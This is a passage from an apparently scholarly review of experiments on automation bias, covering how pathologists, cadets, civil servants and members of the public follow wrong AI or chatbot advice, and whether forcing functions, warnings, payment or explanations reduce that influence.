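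The paper reports this harm as 0.2% of all observations. As a share of the AI's errors, it is 10%. A hospital can use the lower figure to estimate how many extra mistakes to expect, but the higher one is a better measure of how well pathologists caught the AI's errors. Even 10% is low, which shows that a rarely wrong AI need not mislead experts most of the time. Some earlier research found that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate, possibly because they check it less carefully. The trial can't settle whether this happens with pathologists, because it did not vary the AI's error rate.

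### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

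In most rounds, participants gave an answer, then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct. In the remaining rounds, participants received no recommendation.

To study automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against the picture. Across all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. A model limited to trials with wrong AI advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

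Even these rates probably understate the AI's influence, because a participant whose first answer was wrong could not switch to the AI's wrong answer. The practice scores, 77% for cadets and 52% for the public, allow a rough correction. If participants' first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as their practice answers, cadets gave up about 11% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about 35%.

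The practice scores also suggest a simpler explanation for the difference than military training in the use of AI, which is that the cadets were better at telling the aircraft apart. With two possible answers, a score of 52% is hardly better than guessing. Someone who can't identify the aircraft has good reason to follow a system that has undergone "extensive testing and training", while most cadets could see when it was wrong. The difference between cadets and the public remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But five practice rounds measure skill only crudely, so the adjustment may have removed only part of its effect.

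The groups differed in other ways too. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Cadets also knew more about AI and were more likely to study science or engineering. The researchers acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

They also report that cadets and the public showed similar algorithm aversion, rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. This finding is doubtful. The paper says it covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials is too large for that. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so there should be about 1,560 AI trials for the public and 524 for the cadets. The paper counts 1,592 and 516, which must be nearly all the AI trials. It therefore seems to count participants as rejecting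 correct advice even when their first answer was right, the AI agreed and they kept that answer. If so, the figures provide little evidence about aversion in either group.

How the researchers described the source mattered more to cadets than whether it was human. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the source was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, but only slightly more often for an AI (6.5%) than for a human analyst (6.1%). The description made almost no difference to the public. (A separate table gives higher overall rates of switching, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the ratio between the groups is similar.)

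Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible in real life, where tested systems are usually more reliable. In the experiment, however, the description of the system was unrelated to whether its recommendation was correct, so it could not help cadets spot errors. Because a reassuring description nearly doubled how often cadets changed their minds, an army that trains its officers to rely on evidence of testing also has to make sure that the evidence is good.

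### Civil servants, recruiters and lenders

In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in public administration by comparing how closely people followed predictions from an algorithm and from a human expert. Each participant received a prediction from one or the other, together with warning signs from another source. The researchers found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more closely in the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 members of the public, or in the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

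These experiments tested only whether people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert when the same warning signs were present, which is a narrower test than most in this field. The result would have been the same whether participants followed both equally rarely or equally often. The experiments therefore show that people did not favour algorithms over experts, but not that they resisted wrong advice. Other experiments also found that the source of the advice made little difference. The cadets hardly distinguished between an AI and a human analyst, and Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. An agency that replaces an algorithm with a human adviser may therefore find that its staff are just as easy to mislead.

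Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. This can make decisions discriminatory even when the advice is not, because a person may accept unfavourable predictions about one group and question them about another. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, but the civil servants in the third experiment did not.

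The timing of the third experiment may explain the civil servants' behaviour better than their professional experience does. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. Without a similar experiment from before the scandal, nobody can tell how long this effect lasts or whether civil servants elsewhere would behave the same way.

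In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

More vigilance might not have prevented this. A recruiter who sees a low rating for one woman usually can't tell whether a man with the same record would have received a higher one. Discrimination shows up as a pattern across many cases, and a person who reviews them one at a time may never see it. In this respect, a discriminatory recommendation is more like a risk tool's misprediction than like an AI assessment that contradicts seven witnesses. An auditor who compares hundreds of recommendations is much more likely than the recruiter to find the discrimination.

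### How much expertise helped

Three of the experiments allow a comparison between people with more and less expertise.

| Task | Measure | Less expertise | More expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | Gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions | 59.9 points | 36.8 points |
| Estimating tumour cells | Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | – | About 0.18 lower |
| Identifying aircraft | Predicted rate of switching to wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

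Expertise reduced the gap for radiologists by almost two fifths and more than halved the rate at which cadets switched to wrong advice. The figure for pathologists comes from a model in which reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, across four levels from under five years to over 15. Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the model had little data on beginners. The reduction for radiologists depends on only five very experienced readers. Similarly, a study by Kücking and colleagues, cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, found that non-specialists were especially likely to accept incorrect recommendations from a clinical AI.

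The mammography experiment offers the best evidence that experts judged the advice rather than simply resisting it. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than the others did, but performed just as well as them when the suggestions were correct. The pathologists' lower reliance is more ambiguous because it covers both good and bad predictions. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may also make too little use of accurate advice.

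If expertise protects people mainly by letting them check the AI's answer, it should help much less when they can't. This would explain why an AI could mislead doctors about an invented disease in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues. It would also explain why a course on AI did not protect the physicians in Qazi's trial, if the course taught them that language models make mistakes but not how to recognise one in a particular case. The professionals in recidivism studies face the same difficulty when the case file lacks the information that would expose a tool's error.

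Job titles and years of service are therefore a poor guide to who can supervise a system. An agency could instead measure how often its reviewers are right on a sample of cases without the machine's advice. If they do no better than the young adults who scored 52% on the practice aircraft, their approval adds little.

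## Experiments with the general public, from image sorting to chatbots

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people who had worked with a faulty AI kept making its errors after its advice was removed. An agency that tests its reviewers without the machine's advice will therefore measure their current judgement, which working with the machine may already have changed. The paper's three experiments come from the same Deusto laboratory as the simulated court cases. More recent experiments with the public use chatbots, which people often consult by choice and which can answer questions they would otherwise leave blank.

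### Errors that outlasted the advice

Participants in the Deusto experiments sorted images of fictitious tissue samples into healthy and diseased. Each image was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the share of dark cells ranged from 20% to 80%. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was diseased, and the other half learned the opposite rule.

One group sorted the images without AI advice. The other saw a coloured label above each image showing a simulated AI's classification. The AI was right about every mixture except samples with 40% dark cells, which it always misclassified. These wrong-advice cases were harder than most of the others, but people could still see which colour was in the majority.

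In the first experiment, 169 psychology students each sorted 60 images, with or without advice from an AI. The advice was wrong for ten images, none of them among the first ten shown, so students had time to develop some trust in the AI. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten images, compared with 0.7 for students without it. Both groups made almost no errors on the other mixtures.

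In the next experiment, Vicente and Matute tested whether the errors would persist by adding a second phase in which both groups sorted 25 images alone. Because the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, and both groups now did the same task under the same conditions, any difference in errors had to come from the first phase. In the third experiment, one group worked with the AI and then alone, and the other did the reverse. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples with 40% dark cells.

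| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, removing the AI halved the error rate, but it was still more than three times that of people who had never had the AI. In Experiment 3, the error rate hardly fell. Fatigue or lack of practice alone does not explain these errors, because the same people misclassified only 1% or 2% of samples with 60% dark cells, which are just as close to the boundary.

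The second and third experiments also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These had no right answer, and the AI had never labelled any like them. In Experiment 2, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. In Experiment 3, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7. The people who had worked with the AI seem to have learned from it where to draw the line between healthy and diseased, and applied this to new cases.

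In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people who first sorted 40 images alone made few errors. Once the AI appeared, they went wrong in 37% of the cases where its advice was wrong, the same rate as people who had started with the AI. The researchers had expected the first group to be better protected against the wrong labels. Testing reviewers without the AI can therefore show whether they are able to catch its errors, but not whether they will do so when they see its advice.

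In Experiment 3, 81% of participants said they had noticed some of the AI's mistakes. In the first two experiments, participants who made more errors also rated the AI as more accurate, but this correlation disappeared in Experiment 3. The correlation also doesn't prove that trust in the AI came before the errors, because participants rated the AI after the task, and those who hadn't noticed its mistakes would naturally both repeat them and think well of it.

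The paper describes the influence as long-term, which goes beyond its evidence. The unaided phase came straight after the aided one and lasted only 25 or 40 images, which is too short to show how long the influence would last. Participants also apparently received no feedback on their answers, so nothing corrected what they had learned from the AI. A radiologist who later sees biopsy results might unlearn such an error, while an official who never finds out what happened to an applicant might keep it for years.

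### A chatbot that people could choose to consult

The tissue labels appeared whether or not people wanted them, but in Shaw and Nave's (2026) *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, participants decided for each question whether to ask a chatbot. The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

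In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. Within the survey, 238 of them had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the other 121 had none. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The second figure differs from the share of people whom a wrong chatbot misleads, for two reasons.

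First, the follow rate leaves out cases where participants didn't consult the chatbot. They consulted it on 52.8% of the questions it would get wrong, so they followed its error on about 42% of those questions overall. People with more trust in AI consulted it more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who enjoy thinking hard consulted it less. The follow rate might well have been lower if the chatbot had shown its answer to everyone.

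Second, people often get these puzzles wrong without help, and the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to find intuitive. Someone who already believed that the ball costs 10 cents counts as having followed the chatbot if it told them the same.

Comparing accuracy over all questions avoids both problems, because the researchers randomly assigned who had a chatbot and when it was wrong. People without a chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including questions on which they didn't consult it. Access to the chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when it was wrong and raised it by 25 when it was right.

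These figures also allow an estimate of the harm to people who opened the chatbot. If it affected only the questions on which they opened it, which were 52.8% of the total, the overall loss of 14 points means a loss of 27 points on those questions. People followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they read, so they were right on at most 20 of those questions. Without the chatbot, they would have been right on at most 47, so only about 27 of the 80 wrong answers they followed replaced a correct one. That is still more than half of the questions they would have got right.

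Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They concede that deferring to a better system can be rational. Some deference was reasonable here, since chatbots usually solve simple puzzles and participants in the first experiment were not told that this one had hidden instructions to fail. Pooling data from 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave estimate that the odds of a correct answer were 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Like the accuracy gap in the mammography experiment, this ratio combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice, so it does not isolate the harm.

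A second experiment, with 485 participants, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, time pressure lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But participants with the time limit consulted the chatbot no more often than the others, and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3%, compared with 74.6%).

### Questions that people could decline to answer

Participants in that study had to give an answer. In practice, it is sometimes best to admit not knowing, and an official who does so can ask for more evidence or pass the case to a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether having a chatbot's answer makes people less willing to admit they don't know.

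Their five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Participants could always write that they didn't know or leave the answer blank. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on text would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions wrong.

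In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so in later experiments the researchers showed wrong answers it had given earlier. In Study 4, these answers appeared automatically. Some groups in Studies 2 to 4 earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and received nothing for declining to answer.

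| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, unpaid | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, unpaid | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice available, people almost stopped declining to answer, but they gave far fewer correct answers. Across the unpaid groups of the last three studies, the share of answers that were correct was about two thirds lower with AI (9.2%) than without it (27.5%). Marcoccia and colleagues point out that the advice must therefore have replaced many answers that people would have got right.

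The results also help with the selection problem in Shaw and Nave's chatbot study. In Study 2, unpaid participants asked for advice on 5.4 of the six questions, so few people were left out. In Study 4, nobody could avoid the advice and the effects were about as large, so AI advice can evidently also mislead people who would not choose to consult it.

Participants may have been sensibly delegating to the chatbot when they declined to answer less often, even though its advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out, but participants did not know that the researchers had selected questions the model would fail, and were never told which model they were using. The researchers also found that three more advanced models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered five of the six questions correctly. It was therefore reasonable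 for participants who had no idea what pet a cartoon character owned to assume that a chatbot would know.

Giving up a correct answer is harder to excuse, because the people who did so had some knowledge of their own. But a person who vaguely remembers a film may still reasonably trust an answer that sounds certain over their own memory.

The experiments don't measure how often chatbots err, since the researchers built the error rate into the questions. They also don't show how often people decline when a chatbot is usually right, which Marcoccia and colleagues list as an open question. In that situation, fewer people declining might be an improvement.

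It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI. An answer from a search engine or a stranger would give participants something to write down too, and no group in these experiments got the same wrong answers from another source. The researchers counted blank responses and random typing as declining, along with honest admissions of ignorance. Some participants without AI may have skipped questions out of boredom, and having an answer to copy would also reduce that.

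### What payment for accuracy changed

Paying participants for accuracy is a way to test whether people follow wrong advice because they have no reason to care. Marcoccia and colleagues used a payment rule under which a person who wants to earn as much as possible should answer only when at least 50% sure. They predicted that payment would make people decline to answer more often, but that this effect would be smaller when people had AI advice.

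Participants in Study 3 declined more often when paid, by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. In Study 4, the increase was statistically significant only with AI, and in Study 2 it was not significant in either group. The researchers suspect that participants in Study 2 forgot about the money, because the survey mentioned it only at the start, whereas the later surveys repeated it at every question. None of the three studies confirmed the prediction that AI would weaken the effect of payment. Payment had a much smaller effect than the AI on how often participants declined, and paid participants with AI still declined much less often than unpaid participants without it.

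This choice cost participants money, whereas declining every question would have cost them nothing. In the paid groups of Study 3, people without AI answered 27% of the six questions correctly and 32% incorrectly, which implies an average loss of about 3 cents. People with AI answered 16% correctly and 76% incorrectly, which implies an average loss of about 36 cents.

Payment helped people reject the wrong advice. When AI was available, payment raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three studies. Participants who could choose whether to see advice asked for it somewhat less often when paid, on 4.5 instead of 5.3 of the six questions in Study 3. But accuracy also rose in Study 4, where the advice was always on the screen, so paid participants must also have rejected more of the advice they saw. Looking up answers elsewhere seems unlikely to explain most of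 the gain, though the researchers did not record whether participants did this. Paid participants without AI had the same reason to look things up, but in Studies 3 and 4 they did no better than unpaid ones.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, combined payment with feedback. Participants in one group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than just more suspicious.

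However, payment and feedback improved people's own reasoning too. On the one question that each participant answered without the chatbot, accuracy was 42.4% in the control group and 64.2% in the group with payment and feedback. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, it was 30.7% and 45.5%. Wrong advice therefore cost the control group 28% of its correct answers and the other group 29%. People rejected more wrong advice, but this may be mainly because more of them had worked out the right answer. (With only one unaided question per person, the comparison is too imprecise to exclude a moderate protective effect.)

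On the film questions, by contrast, wrong advice reduced correct answers by 61% to 74% among unpaid participants and by 41% to 48% among paid participants. The type of task may explain why this result was different. More effort helps people solve a puzzle whether or not a chatbot is present, but it can't help them remember a film they have never seen. On the film questions, payment could therefore affect little except how people treated the advice. In the recidivism study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, where people could neither work out the answer nor remember it, paying for accuracy had no effect on how they used the advice.

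Shaw and Nave's experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. The feedback was probably important, because it let participants discover within a few questions that the chatbot was unreliable. Officials rarely get feedback that quickly.

### When advice raises confidence and when it lowers it

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it. Some increase was reasonable, because the chatbot's correct answers helped accuracy more than its wrong ones hurt it. But averaging accuracy across the questions the chatbot got right and those it got wrong gives about 51% with the chatbot and 46% without it, so confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy. Confidence also did not fall significantly when a participant happened to receive more wrong answers.

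The change was much larger in Study 2 of Marcoccia and colleagues, the only one of their studies that measured confidence. Without AI or payment, participants rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, close to the 28% of film questions they got right. With a chatbot but no payment, they rated it at 75.9 and got 10% right. When they were paid, the gap in confidence was only slightly smaller, with averages of 37.7 without the chatbot and 73.5 with it.

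By contrast, a 2026 study of 440 people in the journal *Decision Support Systems* linked conflicting AI advice to lower confidence. Psychologists would normally expect this. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became less confident when they received conflicting cues, and they find it striking that wrong advice raised people's confidence in their own experiment.

The findings are compatible because they make different comparisons. The chatbot studies compare people who have AI advice with people who have none. A link between conflict and confidence is about how closely the advice matches what the person already thinks. Someone might be 60% sure of an answer alone, 80% sure after a chatbot agrees and 50% sure after it disagrees. If the chatbot agrees often enough, it raises average confidence even though every disagreement lowers it.

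Wrong advice doesn't always conflict with what a person already thinks. A participant who doesn't know what colour the turtle is has no opinion for the chatbot to contradict, and average confidence of 29.6 suggests that this was common. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, so the chatbot's wrong advice often confirmed people's mistakes, while its correct advice was more likely to surprise them. That may be why confidence in their third experiment was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The pathologists and doctors described earlier showed a similar pattern when an AI repeated their errors.

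Neither chatbot study asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, so the results can't distinguish people whose own answer conflicted with the advice from people who had no answer of their own. Recording a first answer and a confidence rating would make this possible.

In oversight, a reviewer's doubts are therefore most useful as a warning when the reviewer has formed an opinion that the machine can contradict. When the machine supplies the only answer, the reviewer may feel sure of it just because it exists.

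### Disliking AI and following it anyway

Evidence is mixed on whether people who are wary of AI are harder to mislead. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors if they had favourable attitudes to AI or if correcting an error took extra effort. The effort result suggests that a tedious override form could also discourage people from correcting errors.

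In experiments published in 2026, Kappes and colleagues found that disliking AI did not protect people from its influence. An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes what seems to be the same line of research. Participants said whether they would prefer a human or an AI adviser, then played an investment game for real money over 26 or 32 rounds. The published work had more than 1,250 participants, according to the Ukrainian news outlet Ракурс, in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*. They made a first investment decision, saw advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change their decision. Most said they preferred human advisers, but AI advice changed their decisions just as much as human advice did.

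These results are easier to reconcile if preferring a human adviser is separated from doubting an AI's reliability. A person can prefer to deal with a human and still believe that a computer is good at picking investments. Shaw and Nave measured trust, which is closer to a belief about reliability, and found that it predicted both how often people consulted the chatbot and how often they followed its errors. In the investment game, people did not choose their adviser, so those who disliked AI could not avoid it. In ordinary life, dislike of AI might protect people by keeping them from asking it for advice, but an official whose employer has installed a system doesn't have that option.

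The investment game measures how much advice changes decisions, whether the advice is good or bad. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested plainly bad advice in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell by almost 30 points. About 3,700 people took part, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

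Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also influenced people's choices in this experiment, but significantly less than the chatbot did. In the investment game, however, human and AI advice had equal influence. One possible reason for the difference is that the chatbot could argue its case in conversation, and that its advantage came from what it wrote rather than from being an AI. Learning that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not reduce its influence on participants.

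## Experiments that tried to reduce the influence of wrong advice

Besides disclosing a chatbot's commercial interest, researchers have tried to make people more careful with advice by changing when they see it, what accompanies it, and what they will have to answer for afterwards. These measures may also make people reject correct advice, so studies need to count those rejections as well as the errors prevented.

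### Making people think before they see the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement and makes a person think more deliberately. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies such steps in AI-assisted writing, traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Another forcing function is asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer. If people follow wrong advice because they anchor on it or want to save effort, this should help.

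*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained why. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few. Participants could catch this error because the main source was in the photograph but not on the AI's list of ingredients.

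Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Another group had no AI. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
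| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points when people saw them immediately and by 22 points with a forcing function, so the forcing functions prevented almost half of this loss. But they made no significant difference to accuracy over all questions. Since the AI was right three quarters of the time, the table implies that people who saw a correct suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient in about 72% of cases, compared with only 67% with a forcing function. This 5-point drop is imprecise because it is calculated from rounded averages, but it explains why the large benefit on questions with wrong advice nearly disappeared in the overall result.

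The three forcing functions did not differ significantly. Answering first may therefore protect people no better than a 30-second delay, although the experiment was too small to detect modest differences.

Participants found the systems with forcing functions more complex, rating their complexity 2.95 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.64 for the others. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. Participants preferred either kind of AI to none. Surprisingly, people who enjoy hard thinking trusted the systems less with a forcing function (3.56 on average) than without one (3.89), while everyone else's average trust was 3.93 in both cases.

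Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people who enjoy thinking benefited most from forcing functions, and worry that using them could widen the gap between these people and others. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The groups differed clearly only in the share who also chose the best replacement.

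### Judging first with a real risk tool

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports experiments in which some people judged each case before seeing a tool's prediction. The tool's errors were real mispredictions, not planted mistakes. In one task, 1,156 laypeople estimated how likely defendants were to be arrested or miss court if released before trial. In another, 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each participant judged 40 cases under one of six conditions.

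Participants assessing defendants were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the tool's score and then revised it. They averaged 0.782 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.774 for participants who saw the score together with the defendant's profile and 0.750 for those who worked without the tool. The tool alone scored about 0.80. Judging first also gave the best results for loans, at 0.813 compared with 0.802 for seeing the score immediately.

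The judge-first group's initial estimates for defendants already averaged 0.772 before participants saw the tool's score for each case, so most of this accuracy did not come from combining two opinions on a case. Participants had apparently learned from the tool's scores for earlier cases how to make better predictions. Such learning can also do harm, as when Vicente and Matute's participants learned an error from an AI's labels and kept making it.

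In the risk experiment, participants generally did better in the conditions where their estimates matched the tool's more often, so judging first probably did not help by making them more resistant to the tool. The food experiment also favours judging first, but there the benefit was that people followed fewer planted errors, whereas in the risk experiment people made better predictions with a tool that was usually more accurate than they were.

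Having participants judge before seeing the score also seems to have reduced racial disparities. Participants who saw the score immediately tended to go above it for Black defendants and below it for white defendants, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. For those who judged first, the difference was 0.6 points. Another of Green and Chen's measures shows a larger reduction, but it compares each participant's final estimate with their own first one, so it leaves out any racial bias already in the first estimate.

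In another condition, the form already had the tool's estimate filled in, and participants had to change it if they disagreed. Their accuracy was not significantly different from that of people who only saw the score, although a pre-filled estimate, like the confirm button in RisCanvi, might be expected to strengthen anchoring. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* found no anchoring, and the effect of order on final decisions in the Deusto experiments was unclear. Together, these results suggest that rearranging the steps has at most a modest effect on final judgements.

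### The warnings that Wisconsin requires

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges must receive warnings before they use COMPAS scores in sentencing (*State v. Loomis*, *Harvard Law Review*, 2017). One required warning is that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk. According to Green and Chen, the court also emphasised that judges should use their discretion when they apply a score to an individual defendant.

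A warning can work by lowering people's opinion of the tool and so the weight they give its scores. But a general warning applies equally to every score, so a judge who reads that COMPAS has limitations still doesn't know whether its score for a particular defendant is wrong.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the required warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. The 878 participants, American laypeople with jury experience, judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

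An estimate can change without affecting the decision if it stays on the same side of the person's threshold for release. Someone who would detain any defendant with a risk above 30% will still detain one whose estimated risk falls from 70% to 55%. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, by contrast, a recommendation can change the decision while the estimate stays the same.

The researchers tried several ways to make the warnings more effective. Rewriting them in plain language and adding that the machine's predictions had low accuracy made essentially no difference. The warnings also had no effect on bail decisions when participants saw the prediction without having to decide first. Feedback and payment for accuracy had only a small effect. Adding strong graphical warnings to the feedback and payment made participants follow the advice less, but the reduction was greater for advice that was closer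 to the truth.

This failure is less surprising because participants in the earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues already gave the program's advice too little weight. Similar participants would need encouragement to use the advice more, but a warning discourages its use.

A smaller test gave a similar result. In the first of the two COMPAS experiments described earlier, another 75 people saw the warning about minority offenders below each score. They judged 53.5% of defendants correctly, compared with 51.0% for those who saw the score alone, but the difference was not significant. Participants did not mention the warning when the researchers asked how they had used the scores.

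Warnings may be more useful when people have good evidence to rely on instead. Álvarez Lafuente's students had testimony, and some moved back towards it after his warning, but the participants judging COMPAS scores had only a short profile.

### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

A plausible explanation makes an AI's answer more persuasive even if the answer is wrong, although explanations should let people check the reasoning and reject the answer if the reasoning is bad. Yacoby and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased people's trust in incorrect recommendations, and evidence that explanations can increase trust even when they misrepresent how the algorithm works. The physicians described earlier showed a similar pattern when they approved of a language model's sources.

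The food experiment shows that an explanation is not enough to make people notice an obvious error. Participants could see which ingredients the AI had recognised, yet 64% picked its wrong ingredient when they saw the suggestion immediately. The experiment can't show whether the explanation made people more likely to follow the wrong advice, because every group with an AI received an explanation.

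In one condition of Green and Chen's experiment, participants saw both the tool's estimate and the facts that had made it notably higher or lower. The researchers hoped this would keep people from counting facts twice, as participants in *Disparate Interactions* had done. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing the estimate alone.

The researchers also checked whether people relied more on the tool when its predictions were better. They did in only one of the ten combinations of task and condition, where people saw predictions about loans with explanations. People who saw predictions about defendants with explanations relied on the tool less when it was more accurate. However, this test counts any prediction that turned out wrong as poor advice, and participants could rarely have spotted those from a profile.

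### Explaining an AI's bias in parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested explanations about the AI's overall fairness. They asked 48 American laypeople to grant or deny parole to candidates based on records of defendants from Broward County. They created versions of each record with different combinations of race and sex, so criminal histories were the same across groups.

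Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The order of the three conditions varied. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was, which group the bias disadvantaged, and how much each kind of information contributed to it. The researchers generated the charts at random and made the AI's recommendations right exactly half the time.

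The researchers measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, whether or not it was right. Agreement was 58.9% without the charts and 56.6% with them, and the difference was not significant. Someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it 50% of the time on average, so the recommendations had only a small influence in either condition.

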